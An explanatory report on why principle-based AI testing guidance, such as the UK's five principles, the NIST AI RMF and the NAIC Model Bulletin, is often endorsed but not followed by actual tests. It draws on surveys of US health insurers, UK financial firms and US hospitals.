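# Why recommended AI testing practices go unadopted when they are principle-based rather than prescriptive

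## What makes an AI testing recommendation principle-based or prescriptive?

AI testing is any planned check of an AI system's behaviour, before or after its release. Banks, hospitals, employers and the companies that build large AI models all have reasons to test, and governments and standards bodies have published a lot of testing advice. Much of it names an aim, such as fairness or safety, and leaves the firm to choose the test, the threshold and the timing. A firm can endorse such an aim without ever running a test. This may happen because the advice is too vague to act on, or because of weak enforcement, cost or immature test methods. Choosing between these explanations requires defining "vague" and deciding what counts as adopting a recommendation.

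AI tests differ in what they measure. A bias test compares a system's data, errors or outcomes across groups. For example, a bank might run last year's loan applications through its credit model and compare approval rates for women and men. A drift check looks for model drift, a change in performance as new data becomes less like the data the model learned from. Suppose a bank's fraud detector caught 90 of every 100 confirmed frauds at launch. If the bank tests it each month on new cases and the figure falls to 78, fraudsters have probably changed their methods. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused. A developer might put the model in an isolated network, instruct it to break into a series of deliberately flawed machines, and count how many it enters without help.

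### From principle to rule

A principle-based expectation states an aim and leaves the method to the firm. A prescriptive rule specifies which test to run, on what data, how often and with what threshold. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "drive at a reasonable speed" as an example of a principle and a limit of 70 miles per hour as an example of a rule. Most real expectations fall between the two. The following invented expectation about bias testing is written at four levels of specificity.

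| Level | Wording | What the lender still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit models should be fair. | Everything, including whether to test |
| 2 | Lenders should test credit models for unfair differences between groups of applicants. | The groups, the metric, the data, the timing and the size of gap that is unfair |
| 3 | Before release and once a year afterwards, lenders should compare the approval rates of men and women and record the result. | The data, and the size of gap that is too large |
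| 4 | By 31 March each year, lenders should take all applications decided in the previous calendar year, divide the lower of the two sexes' approval rates by the higher, and correct any model that scores below 0.80. | How to correct a model that fails |

A rough way to place an expectation on this scale is to ask whether two honest people with the same facts would agree that a firm had met it. They could settle this by arithmetic under the level 4 wording, but they could disagree indefinitely, and for good reasons, about whether a firm had met "credit models should be fair". Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, 800 of the men and 600 of the women would repay, and a model approves exactly those people. Comparing error rates shows no gap between the sexes, because the model makes no errors. Comparing approval rates shows 80 per cent for men and 60 per cent for women, a ratio of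 0.75, so the model fails at level 4. At level 1, the lender decides which of these tests fairness calls for.

A precise rule is not necessarily a good one. A ban on using race as an input to a model is clear, but Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that a model can still learn to discriminate from variables that track race, such as postal codes. An expectation can also be precise in some respects and open in others. The same article cites a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, issued under an executive order that President Trump has since rescinded, which called on federal agencies to test their AI in real-world conditions at least once a year and after any significant modification. The memorandum specified the frequency and setting of the tests but left the metric and the pass mark open.

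### The UK's five principles

British policy on AI sits close to the principle end. In a white paper of March 2023 the government set out five principles for all sectors:

- safety, security and robustness, which includes assessing and managing risks for as long as a system is in use
- transparency and explainability, to a degree that suits the system
- fairness in how systems treat people and markets
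- accountability and governance, with clear lines of responsibility for each system
- contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a harmful AI decision

Ministers asked existing regulators, including those for finance, medicines and data protection, to interpret the principles within their own fields. They did not put the principles into law or create an AI regulator.

Under the UK's fairness principle, AI systems should not undermine legal rights, "discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes". The principle does not specify a metric, dataset or date, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) chose not to supply them. Its guidance to regulators, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), states that "there is not one description of fairness" and leaves each regulator to describe a fair outcome for its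 own sector. It lists technical standards that might help, including one on bias and one on testing AI-based systems, but states that DSIT does not endorse any of them. It also suggests that regulators consider how companies could regularly "test or carry out due diligence" on a system's functioning, resilience and security, which means a firm could do the due diligence on paper and run no test.

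Both regulators and firms have discretion. DSIT described the principles as voluntary and their use as "ultimately at regulators' discretion", so a regulator may decide whether and how far to adopt a principle. The firm then decides how to respond to whatever the regulator publishes, and DSIT encouraged regulators to promote understanding "rather than setting out step-by-step processes". Binding law still applies alongside the principles, so a lender whose model discriminates may break the Equality Act 2010 even if it is unaware of the white paper.

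The present government has kept its predecessor's approach, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*. Baroness Lloyd, a DSIT minister, defended it in November 2025, telling peers that "AI is already regulated in the UK" (quoted in Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*). Members of both Houses disagreed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calling the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asking for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The government's reply of 20 November 2026 stressed the role of the existing regulators, and in early December ministers still had no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

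### Specificity, binding force and verification

The UK principles are vague. They are also voluntary, and they contain no arrangement for anyone to check what a firm has done about them. These are separate properties:

- **Specificity** is how precisely an expectation defines what counts as meeting it.
- **Binding force** runs from voluntary advice, through matters that a supervisor asks about, to legal duties with penalties.
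- **Verification** is whether anyone outside the responsible team checks that the team ran the test and ran it well.

All four wordings for lenders use "should". A trade association could print the level 4 wording in a leaflet that nobody enforces, and a parliament could write the level 1 wording into a statute with heavy fines.

Scholars of international law faced the same problem with treaties. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) described agreements by their obligation, their precision and their delegation of authority to third parties, and argued that each "can vary independently". The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was legally binding but mostly written in general language. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise rules but still gave outside bodies little authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise and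 expressly not binding. Delegation is only a rough match for verification, because a court that can interpret a rule does not necessarily inspect anyone.

Rules and guidance on testing are nearly as varied. The table gives approximate positions for the UK principles and five others: the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an international standard for managing AI, the risk-management article of the EU's AI Act, New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software and, for comparison, the US food safety rules for meat plants.

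| Instrument | Specificity | Binding force | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK's five AI principles | Low | Voluntary | None built in; depends on each regulator |
| NIST AI RMF | Low | Voluntary | None built in |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Medium: management processes, no test thresholds | Voluntary | Outside audit, if the firm seeks certification |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Medium: required steps, no test thresholds | Legal duty for high-risk systems, phased in | Mostly the provider's own assessment; authorities can investigate |
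| New York City bias audit law | High: yearly audit and set metrics, but no pass mark | Legal duty | Independent auditor |
| US meat and poultry safety plans | Medium: required steps, limits set by the plant | Legal duty | Government inspectors |

The two vaguest instruments here are also voluntary and unchecked, while the most specific is a legal duty with an outside auditor. If, hypothetically, 20 per cent of firms ran a bias test under guidance like the UK's and 80 per cent did so under a law like New York's, the 60-point difference could come from the clearer instructions, the threat of a penalty, the auditor, or some mixture. Low adoption of vague guidance is therefore weak evidence that vagueness is to blame. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, the peer Holmes (2026), who is campaigning for an AI Bill, blames "partial or non-adherence" to the UK principles on their being voluntary,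 and low adoption fits that explanation as well as it fits vagueness.

Better evidence would come from cases in which specificity changes while the other two properties stay roughly constant, as they did between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. An AI equivalent would be a pair of voluntary standards, one with a named metric and one without, or a legal duty that a regulator later specifies in detail. Even then, it would probably be hard to isolate the effect of specificity, because making a rule more specific also makes it easier to enforce. An inspector can check a ratio against 0.80 in an afternoon, but must decide what "fair" means before checking whether a system is fair.

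### Rules about means, results and management

Expectations also differ in which part of a firm's work they address. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide that work into planning, acting and output, and classify regulation by the part it governs. A rule about means governs acting, for example by requiring a specific test. A rule about results governs output, for example by requiring an error rate below 5 per cent. A rule about management governs planning, for example by requiring the firm to have a testing plan and follow it.

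Their leading example of a management rule is food safety. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where they can control each one, set a limit for each point, decide how often to check it, plan what to do when a reading breaches the limit, and keep records. Each plant chooses its own limits and methods and doesn't need advance approval for its plan. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat can be in violation even if its paperwork is in order.

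Coglianese and Lazer found management-based rules most useful where firms differ widely and regulators cannot easily monitor the output. Coglianese and Crum think AI is such a case because the systems are too varied and change too quickly for uniform tests. They read both the NIST framework and Article 9 of the EU Act, with its "continuous iterative process" of risk management, as management-based. They allow for exceptions such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can reasonably face the same performance test as any other brake. They also class the Act's provision on the "statistical properties" of training data as a fixed standard, although the Act requires only "appropriate" properties, which leaves much of the decision to the firm.

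Any of these rules can be vague or precise. "Keep errors low" and "keep errors below 5 per cent" are both rules about results. The kinds of rule differ in how they affect testing. A rule about means requires the test but may not specify what happens after a bad score. A rule about results need not mention testing, but a firm has to measure something to know that it complies, and if the rule specifies no dataset, the firm can measure on easy cases. Under a management rule, a firm can write a thin plan, follow it faithfully and learn very little, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who reviews the plan. Coglianese and Crum give the example of the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian on a dark Arizona road in 2018. They suggest that if a regulator or outside auditor had reviewed the company's plan, the reviewer might have called for more testing at night.

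### Three depths of adoption

"Adoption", like "vague", can mean different things. At the shallowest level, a firm endorses a principle, for example by signing a pledge or saying in a survey that it supports fair AI. At a deeper level, it has a written policy, such as one requiring every credit model to pass a bias review before release. At the deepest level, it runs the test and can produce a dated record of the model, the data, the metric, the score and the person responsible.

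A firm that has only a written policy may be early in the work, or it may be engaged in symbolic compliance, which means adopting policies, committees or job titles that signal compliance without changing the practice they are meant to govern. Outsiders can't tell which without asking for the firm's testing records. Those records are imperfect evidence, because an engineer who compares error rates informally and writes nothing down has still tested the model. A firm that records a failing score and releases the model anyway has also adopted the test, even if the release was a bad decision.

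The depth that a researcher can measure depends partly on how the expectation is worded. Under the level 4 wording for lenders, the researcher can check whether a bank has the ratio for last year's applications. "Credit models should be fair" doesn't specify a test, so the researcher has to decide what counts. A survey that accepts any fairness check will report a much smaller gap than one that requires a yearly comparison of approval rates, even if both cover the same banks.

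## How many regulated firms run the tests their regulators recommend?

The most detailed figures come from US health insurance. Each state regulates the insurers that do business there, and state regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts guidance for states to adopt. In late 2024, sixteen states sent health insurers a long questionnaire about AI. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner reported the results to the NAIC the following May in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025). Nearly 92 per cent of the companies that answered had governance principles modelled on the NAIC's, but only 70 per cent tested the data behind their models for bias.

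The difference is 18 out of 84 companies. How much it means depends on who answered, what the regulators had asked of them, and what they counted as a test.

### Who had to answer

The states ran the survey under their market-conduct authority, the legal power to examine how an insurer treats its customers. An insurer had to respond if it collected more than $250 million in premiums nationwide in 2023 and did business in one of the sixteen states, or if it held a significant share of one of those states' markets. The states sent the letter on 31 October 2024, responses were due by 22 January 2025, and 93 companies took part. The legal duty to respond is a strength of this survey because firms with little to show tend to skip voluntary ones.

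The states also agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company was complying with the law, and state law kept each company's answers confidential. An insurer that did no bias testing therefore had less reason to hide it than in an ordinary examination. But it was still admitting this to its own regulator, so some temptation to look good probably remained.

The survey's broad definition of AI covered neural networks and chatbots as well as generalised linear models, a family of statistical methods that insurers used long before anyone called them AI. It left out fixed scorecards and tables of points. Under this definition, 78 of the 93 companies used AI, three planned to, five were exploring it and seven had no plans.

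### What the insurers answered

The table below draws on the full counts that NAIC staff published in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* (DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues). Each row covers 84 companies.

| Does the company... | Yes | No | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| have governance principles modelled on the NAIC's? | 77 | 7 | 92% |
| document the accuracy of model outcomes? | 69 | 15 | 82% |
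| test for model drift? | 64 | 20 | 76% |
| test algorithmic outcomes for bias? | 63 | 21 | 75% |
| test modelling data for bias? | 59 | 25 | 70% |
| audit its AI models? | 59 | 25 | 70% |
| document unfair discrimination? | 53 | 31 | 63% |
| infer protected characteristics statistically? | 32 | 52 | 38% |

Humphreys's memorandum lists 63 companies that test for drift and 25 that do not, while the staff report lists 64 and 20. The memorandum's figures add up to 88, but the staff report's add up to 84, as does every other row of the same table, so the memorandum probably contains an error.

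Under the NAIC's AI Principles, AI should be fair and ethical, accountable, compliant, transparent, and "secure, safe and robust". A company answering yes to the first question was reporting that its governance programme documented such principles. Neither publication cross-tabulates the answers, so the totals give only minimum figures for how many companies had the principles but skipped a test. Since 77 companies had the principles and 59 tested their data for bias, at least 18 had the principles but did not run that test. By the same arithmetic, at least 14 had the principles but did not test outcomes for bias, and at least 24 had them but did not document unfair discrimination.

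The states also asked whether companies had adopted practices, in each area of the business, on accountability for the unintended effects of their algorithms. Of the 84 companies, 62 had done so in product pricing and 56 in sales and marketing. These figures are much closer to the testing figures than to the 77 companies with principles, so the largest drop comes before testing, between stating an aim and assigning someone to pursue it.

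One of the two bias questions is about testing the data that goes into a model, and the other is about testing the model's outcomes. To test its data, one insurer compared the rate of missing data across protected groups, and others checked whether the people in the data resembled the population that the model would serve. To test outcomes, one insurer with models that predicted which members would end up in hospital waited until enough time had passed, then compared the models' false alarms and missed cases by age, race and gender. A company could reasonably do only one of these tests. One respondent wrote that it tested outcomes but not data, so the 25 companies in the "no" column for data include at least one that does test for bias.

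To compare a model's errors across racial groups, an insurer has to know its members' race, and many members have never stated it. Insurers can infer it, most commonly by combining a person's name with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each group. One insurer said it first takes race from administrative and clinical records, then fills gaps from other information about the person or family, and only then infers it from name and address, keeping results with a probability of at least 0.9. The 52 companies in the table that do not infer protected characteristics may hold enough self-reported data to test without inference, and they can still compare outcomes by age and sex. But some of them probably cannot test thoroughly for racial bias.

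### Allowing for insurers that do not use AI

Fifteen of the 93 companies did not use AI, and a company without AI generally has nothing to test. The published counts do not separate these companies from the 78 that used AI. Since 84 companies answered the testing questions, between six and 15 of them did not use AI, which leaves 69 to 78 that did.

Twenty-five companies said they did not test modelling data for bias. If all 15 non-users of AI answered no, then 10 of the 69 AI users said no, or about 14 per cent. If all 15 answered yes, then 25 of the 69 AI users said no, or 36 per cent.

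The upper figure is unlikely, because it requires every company without AI to report that it tests the data for its models. A few might have done so honestly. One company without AI in use wrote that it had research projects and prototypes that had not reached production, and a careful team would test those. But if every non-user that answered said no, the share of AI users not testing their data is between 14 per cent, if all 15 non-users answered, and 24 per cent (19 of 78), if only six did. The same calculation gives the following ranges for four of the questions.

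| Share of AI users that did not... | If every non-user said no | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| test modelling data for bias | 14–24% | 36% |
| test outcomes for bias | 9–19% | 30% |
| test for model drift | 7–18% | 29% |
| document unfair discrimination | 23–32% | 45% |

The headline figure of 30 per cent probably overstates how many AI-using insurers skip the data test. A better estimate is between one in seven and one in four. The gap in testing for unfair discrimination remains large on any assumption.

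### What the regulators had recommended

Insurers had guidance beyond the principles. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI, a template that each state can issue under its own name. The Bulletin (NAIC, 2023) opens with a reminder that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the law on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination. Its language on testing is softer. According to a legal summary published by Mondaq (2023), the Bulletin "encourages" insurers to develop ways to check their models and AI systems for errors, bias and possible unfair discrimination. It also lists the information and documents that a regulator may request when assessing an insurer's use of AI.

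This is close to level 2 on the scale of wordings for lenders, because it tells the insurer to look for bias but not how. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* explains that the Bulletin is not a model law or a regulation, and Maryland's commissioner at the time, Kathleen Birrane, called it "an interpretive bulletin". The discrimination laws behind it are binding, however, and an insurer that has done no testing may have difficulty when an examiner asks for the records. In the last committee meeting before adoption, members were still arguing over the word "bias", which appeared in five places in the text.

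By about May 2025, 24 states had adopted the Bulletin and four more had related rules or guidance, according to Mondaq's *The implications and scope of the NAIC model bulletin*. Some states acted too late to influence the survey. Wisconsin, one of the sixteen states behind the questionnaire, issued its version on 18 March, eight weeks after the responses were due (Houdek, 2025, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance*). Large insurers work in many states and would have known the text from elsewhere; one respondent mentioned that Pennsylvania had endorsed it in the spring of 2024. But the survey measured practice less than fourteen months after the NAIC first adopted the Bulletin, and the states had not asked health insurers the same testing questions before, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the testing the Bulletin caused.

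In the survey, 69 of the 84 firms documented accuracy but only 53 documented unfair discrimination, even though the Bulletin's advice on both is similarly vague and carries the same prospect of an examiner's questions. This difference is some reason to doubt that vague wording is the whole explanation for the gap. An insurer loses money on an inaccurate model and already has the data to measure its errors, whereas a discrimination test may require data on race that the insurer lacks and may reveal something the company would rather not have on file. The evidence is suggestive at best, since "unfair discrimination" is also harder to define than accuracy.

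### What a "yes" covered

The states also asked insurers to describe their tests, and the staff report reproduces many of the replies without naming the companies. These replies range from detailed procedures to statements that could apply to almost any company.

The more thorough insurers had written their own prescriptive rules under a principle-based expectation. One evaluated every deployed model for bias as a condition of approval, and a committee chose the groups to compare and the fairness metric. Another tested performance by race, using the federal government's minimum categories, and by set age bands for adults. It had separate instructions for models that work with text or chat, where the concern was how well they served people with limited English. One insurer automatically monitored all the models it introduced in 2024 for drift and occasionally checked older ones by hand.

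Other replies describe much less. One insurer's full answer was "We use industry standard approach to test for bias", although health insurance has no single industry standard for bias testing. Another, asked about bias in outcomes, described only a plan, writing that it was "building systemic tests". A third said that its governance was still developing and that it tested case by case, with a committee looking over the results. One company wrote that it had no specific AI audits but that its ordinary internal and external audits covered the processes in which it used models. Several replies to questions about tests list the committees that oversee AI and mention no tests.

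The staff report does not match these replies to the yes-or-no answers, so we cannot tell how many of the 63 companies that reported testing outcomes had only a plan or a committee. The count would certainly be lower than 63 if it required a dated record of a model, a metric and a score. Of the three depths of adoption, the questionnaire asked about the deepest, but some companies described the middle one.

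Outside suppliers also make it harder to tell how many companies run the tests. Of the 78 companies using AI, 55 per cent built their systems in-house with third-party components, 15 per cent relied on a third party for development, and only 10 per cent developed everything internally. Some insurers counted the supplier's paperwork as the test for purchased systems. One required suppliers to document how they address potential bias, and its contracts might include provisions for detecting it. Another worked with its suppliers to make sure they were testing for drift. Relying on suppliers may be sensible when they have the expertise and the data. But a supplier's test on a national dataset may miss a problem among one insurer's members, and an insurer that relies on that test can still report that it tests.

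### Banks and insurers in the UK

British regulators have put similar questions to a wider range of firms. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their fourth survey of AI in the sector, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Participation was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). Banks, insurers, investment firms and others submitted 196 responses, including 105 complete questionnaires. The results below come from the technology news site DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

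Of the 105 firms, 94 per cent had firm-wide policies, principles or standards on AI. Only around half reported each of ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews and leakage testing. Leakage testing here probably means checking whether a system exposes confidential data. At least about 44 per cent of firms therefore had a policy but no ongoing monitoring.

Firms that did not use AI could also account for part of this gap, but probably not for most of it. Four in five of the 105 firms had already deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Even if every firm that monitored its systems was in this group, about three in eight of the firms in the group did not monitor theirs.

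DIGIT doesn't report how many firms test for bias by comparing outcomes across groups of customers, or how many validate a model before release. Its closest measure to a drift check is monitoring, but a firm can monitor a system's uptime and error messages without measuring whether its predictions are getting worse. The British results are therefore good evidence that policies are more common than routine checks, but weak evidence about how many firms run any particular test. In the same month, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) added some detail on what the regulator considers adequate, with examples of good and poor practice.

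Participation was voluntary, so the results probably make the industry look better than it is. Firms that have thought hard about AI governance are more likely to volunteer, and more likely still to finish a long questionnaire. If so, fewer than half of all British financial firms monitor their AI. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

The share of responding firms that used AI was 58 per cent in 2022, 75 per cent in the previous edition, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and 86 per cent in 2026. The regulators warned that changes in the sample and scope limit comparison. Formal governance was already common in 2024. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84 per cent of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework, and more than half had nine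 or more governance components, such as principles, controls and processes specific to AI.

In the same 2024 survey, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34 per cent claimed a complete understanding. Tech Monitor reported that understanding was poorest at firms that relied on third-party systems. Those systems rose from 33 per cent of reported AI uses in 2024 to 39 per cent in 2026, and from 35 to 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly material to their business. In 2026, 34 per cent of respondents said that limited transparency into external systems was a major constraint on buying them. A firm can test a system it doesn't understand by feeding it cases and checking the answers, but it will find it harder to choose the right cases or explain a bad result.

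In both surveys, over nine in ten firms had principles or policies, and noticeably fewer ran the checks. The figures of 70 or 75 per cent for American health insurers and half for British financial firms don't show that the Americans test more. Answering was compulsory only in the American survey, which asked about bias and drift, whereas the British survey asked about monitoring and reviews.

### Australia, Singapore and US hospitals

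The British figure of 94 per cent covers any AI policy, whether or not it mentions fairness. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services and consumer credit, reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms for *Beware the gap* (REP 798, 2024). Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. This does not show how many firms ran a bias test, but a firm whose policies never mention bias is unlikely to test for it routinely. The figure suggests that some of the drop between principles and tests happens because firms leave fairness and bias out of their policies.

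The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed selected banks and described the good practices it found in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The paper is useful to a bank that wants to know how its peers validate and monitor models. It is less useful for measuring the gap between recommended and actual testing, because the regulator picked the banks and did not set out to publish an adoption rate for each test.

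*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models, for instance to estimate which patients were likely to deteriorate. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 per cent had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 44 per cent had used such data to evaluate them for bias.

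These percentages cover only hospitals that used models, so they don't have the problem with the insurers' denominator. The question was also stricter than the NAIC's, since a supplier's evaluation on other hospitals' patients did not count. That may be one reason the bias figure is so much lower than the insurers' 70 or 75 per cent. Of the hospitals with models, 79 per cent got them from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had developed their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

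Like the insurers, the hospitals tested for accuracy more often than for bias. The link with operating margins also suggests that money and staff matter, though richer hospitals differ from poorer ones in many other ways.

### How far to trust firms' own answers

All of these surveys rely mainly on self-reporting, and a "no" is more reliable than a "yes". A company gains nothing by telling its regulator that it does not test for bias, so it is probably telling the truth. A company that says it does test may be describing a yearly comparison of error rates or a committee that discusses fairness. Once companies without AI are excluded, the number of "no" answers is therefore best treated as a minimum for the number of firms that do not test. Some firms that answer "no" do test, for example when the compliance officer who fills in the form does not know that an analytics team checks a model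 informally, but they are probably outnumbered by firms that overstate their testing.

Counting companies also hides how much each one tests. A company that tests two of its forty models can truthfully answer yes to the NAIC's questions. If those two are its riskiest models, it may be doing better than a rival that runs a superficial check on everything. None of the published counts shows how often firms test, what result they would consider a failure, or whether a failed test has ever delayed a release.

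The survey may also have fewer independent answers than respondents. Several of the insurers' written replies appear more than once in identical or nearly identical words, including long accounts of audit procedures. The most likely explanation is that sister companies in one insurance group submitted the same text. If one group's compliance office answered for five companies, its decision on whether to test is counted five times. With only 84 respondents, a few such groups could move the percentages by several points.

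A single survey also cannot separate the possible causes. Every insurer in the NAIC's sample had access to the same Bulletin, so the data contain no group that received more specific instructions or faced stricter enforcement. The states asked insurers without AI why they had not adopted it. Those insurers most often cited the lack of a compelling business reason, and only three were waiting for regulatory guidance. The states did not ask companies that used AI without testing it why they did not test, although the answers would have helped to separate confusion about what to do from a lack of staff, data or interest.

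An examiner could settle some of these doubts by choosing three of an insurer's models at random and asking for the latest bias test on each, with its date, data, metric and score. The states already have the legal authority to do this, and the NAIC has since shifted its work towards examinations, with a questionnaire for examiners in 2026.

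## How widely are the NIST frameworks followed?

Some of the health insurers in the American survey reported following outside standards, including NIST's. Most firms that use AI never receive such a questionnaire, and nobody has a reliable count of how many follow the NIST AI RMF, though it is the obvious place for many American companies to look for advice on testing. The framework leaves so many choices open that following it can mean anything from running a full programme of tests to documenting why the firm ran none.

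### How the framework is built

NIST is a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, and it cannot penalise a firm for ignoring its advice. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, published in January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and training. Under Map, a firm writes down what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the firm does about the results, including whether to release the system. The functions are divided into categories and then into 72 subcategories, 22 of them under Measure.

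The introduction to Measure says that AI systems "should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation". The subcategory on bias, MEASURE 2.11, is a single sentence saying that fairness and bias, as the firm identified them under Map, "are evaluated and results are documented". It doesn't specify the groups to compare, the metric, the dataset, the date or the size of gap that would count as a failure.

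Other subcategories let firms decide what counts as passing. A system's remaining safety risk should not exceed the firm's risk tolerance, but the firm sets that tolerance. The firm can measure performance "qualitatively or quantitatively". It should start with the most significant risks and document any that "will not – or cannot – be measured", so it can skip a test and still follow the framework if it records the omission.

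Two lenders could handle fairness in their credit models very differently and both say, with some justification, that they follow the framework. Suppose one, Northern Bank, compares approval and error rates by sex, age and inferred race every quarter, has analysts who did not build the model check the work, and keeps the results. The other, Southern Bank, records that its model could treat racial groups differently, that it has no data on race, and that it will not measure this risk. It has a committee discuss fairness once a year.

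Southern Bank interprets the framework narrowly. A firm that took every Measure item seriously would document its test sets and metrics, monitor its systems in use, and involve independent assessors or experts from outside the development team. It would probably have most of the dated records that distinguish actual testing from a policy. The framework describes a good testing programme fairly well, but an outsider can't use it to show that a particular firm lacks one.

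### More specific guidance from NIST

NIST supplements the framework with an online Playbook of suggested actions. The suggestions in its testing section, *Measure*, include breaking results down "by race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability, region", defining acceptable limits for a system's performance, and recording a justification for each risk that the firm decides not to measure. The Playbook's only guidance on timing is a question for the firm to answer about what would be "an appropriate interval for checking" that a system is still accurate and unbiased.

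The *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024 is even more specific. A NIST profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology, here systems that generate text, images and other content. This one covers 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions. For bias, it names benchmarks that a developer could run, such as Winogender, which uses sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun to test whether a model associates certain jobs with men or women.

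| NIST guidance | What it suggests on bias | What the firm still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework (2023) | Evaluate bias and document the results | Groups, metric, data, timing, pass mark, and whether to measure at all |
| Playbook | Compare results across groups; set acceptable limits | Metric, timing and the limits themselves |
| Generative AI Profile (2024) | Run suitable benchmarks; compare performance across groups; probe the system with adversarial prompts | Which benchmarks, how often, and the pass mark |

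All three documents are voluntary, and no outsider checks whether a firm has followed them, so they differ mainly in how specific they are. If vagueness were the main obstacle, firms would follow the Profile's more specific suggestions more often than the framework's, but nobody appears to have measured how often firms follow either.

NIST's more recent work is mostly about how to run an evaluation well. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, about testing language models with fixed sets of questions and automatic scoring. The draft concentrates on measuring capabilities, and its first practices are defining the evaluation's purpose and choosing a benchmark that serves it. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy was "necessary but insufficient" and urged NIST to make reliability a separate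 objective. Civil rights and civil society groups, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), praised the work on validity and reproducibility and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

AI 800-3, a companion publication from February 2026, covers the statistics of benchmark scores. A score is partly luck, because a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different result. NIST tested a family of statistical models on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases the method measured this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This helps a firm judge whether one model really outperforms another, but the firm still has to decide what score is good enough.

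Three more drafts followed in the second half of 2026:

- In July, NIST released templates for public documentation of AI systems. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), comments closed on 16 September, and NIST plans to pass the final draft to a standards body. ANSI is the American National Standards Institute.
- In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on AI 200-2, a four-stage method for designing an evaluation. ANSI (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own tests instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all" ones.
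- On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with an AI system's help and what they can do without it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI.

The August draft adds detail on how to design a test but deliberately leaves the choice of test to the organisation, which shows that NIST has not been moving steadily from principles towards rules. Leaving that choice open may well be sensible for an agency whose readers include hospitals, car makers and chatbot developers, but a firm could adopt every draft and still avoid measuring the risk that mattered most.

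NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice on the online edition of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 text has a category on workforce diversity, which NIST is unlikely to keep intact. The instruction does not mention bias testing, so it is less clear whether MEASURE 2.11 will change.

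### Popular figures for adoption

A popular claim is that 40 to 60 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use the AI RMF, but no survey with a stated sample and question appears to support it. The wide range is another reason for doubt, since a real count of 500 named companies would give a single number. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, from the website AI Era, describes the framework as "cited by 78% of large enterprises implementing AI solutions" but gives no visible source. A company can also cite a framework in an annual report without any of its engineers having read it.

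NIST publishes a collection of endorsements on its website. In one, the trade association BSA says it looks forward to working with its members on how best to promote the framework. In another, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology praises the framework as a foundation for more customised approaches. In these statements, neither organisation reports that anyone has run a test.

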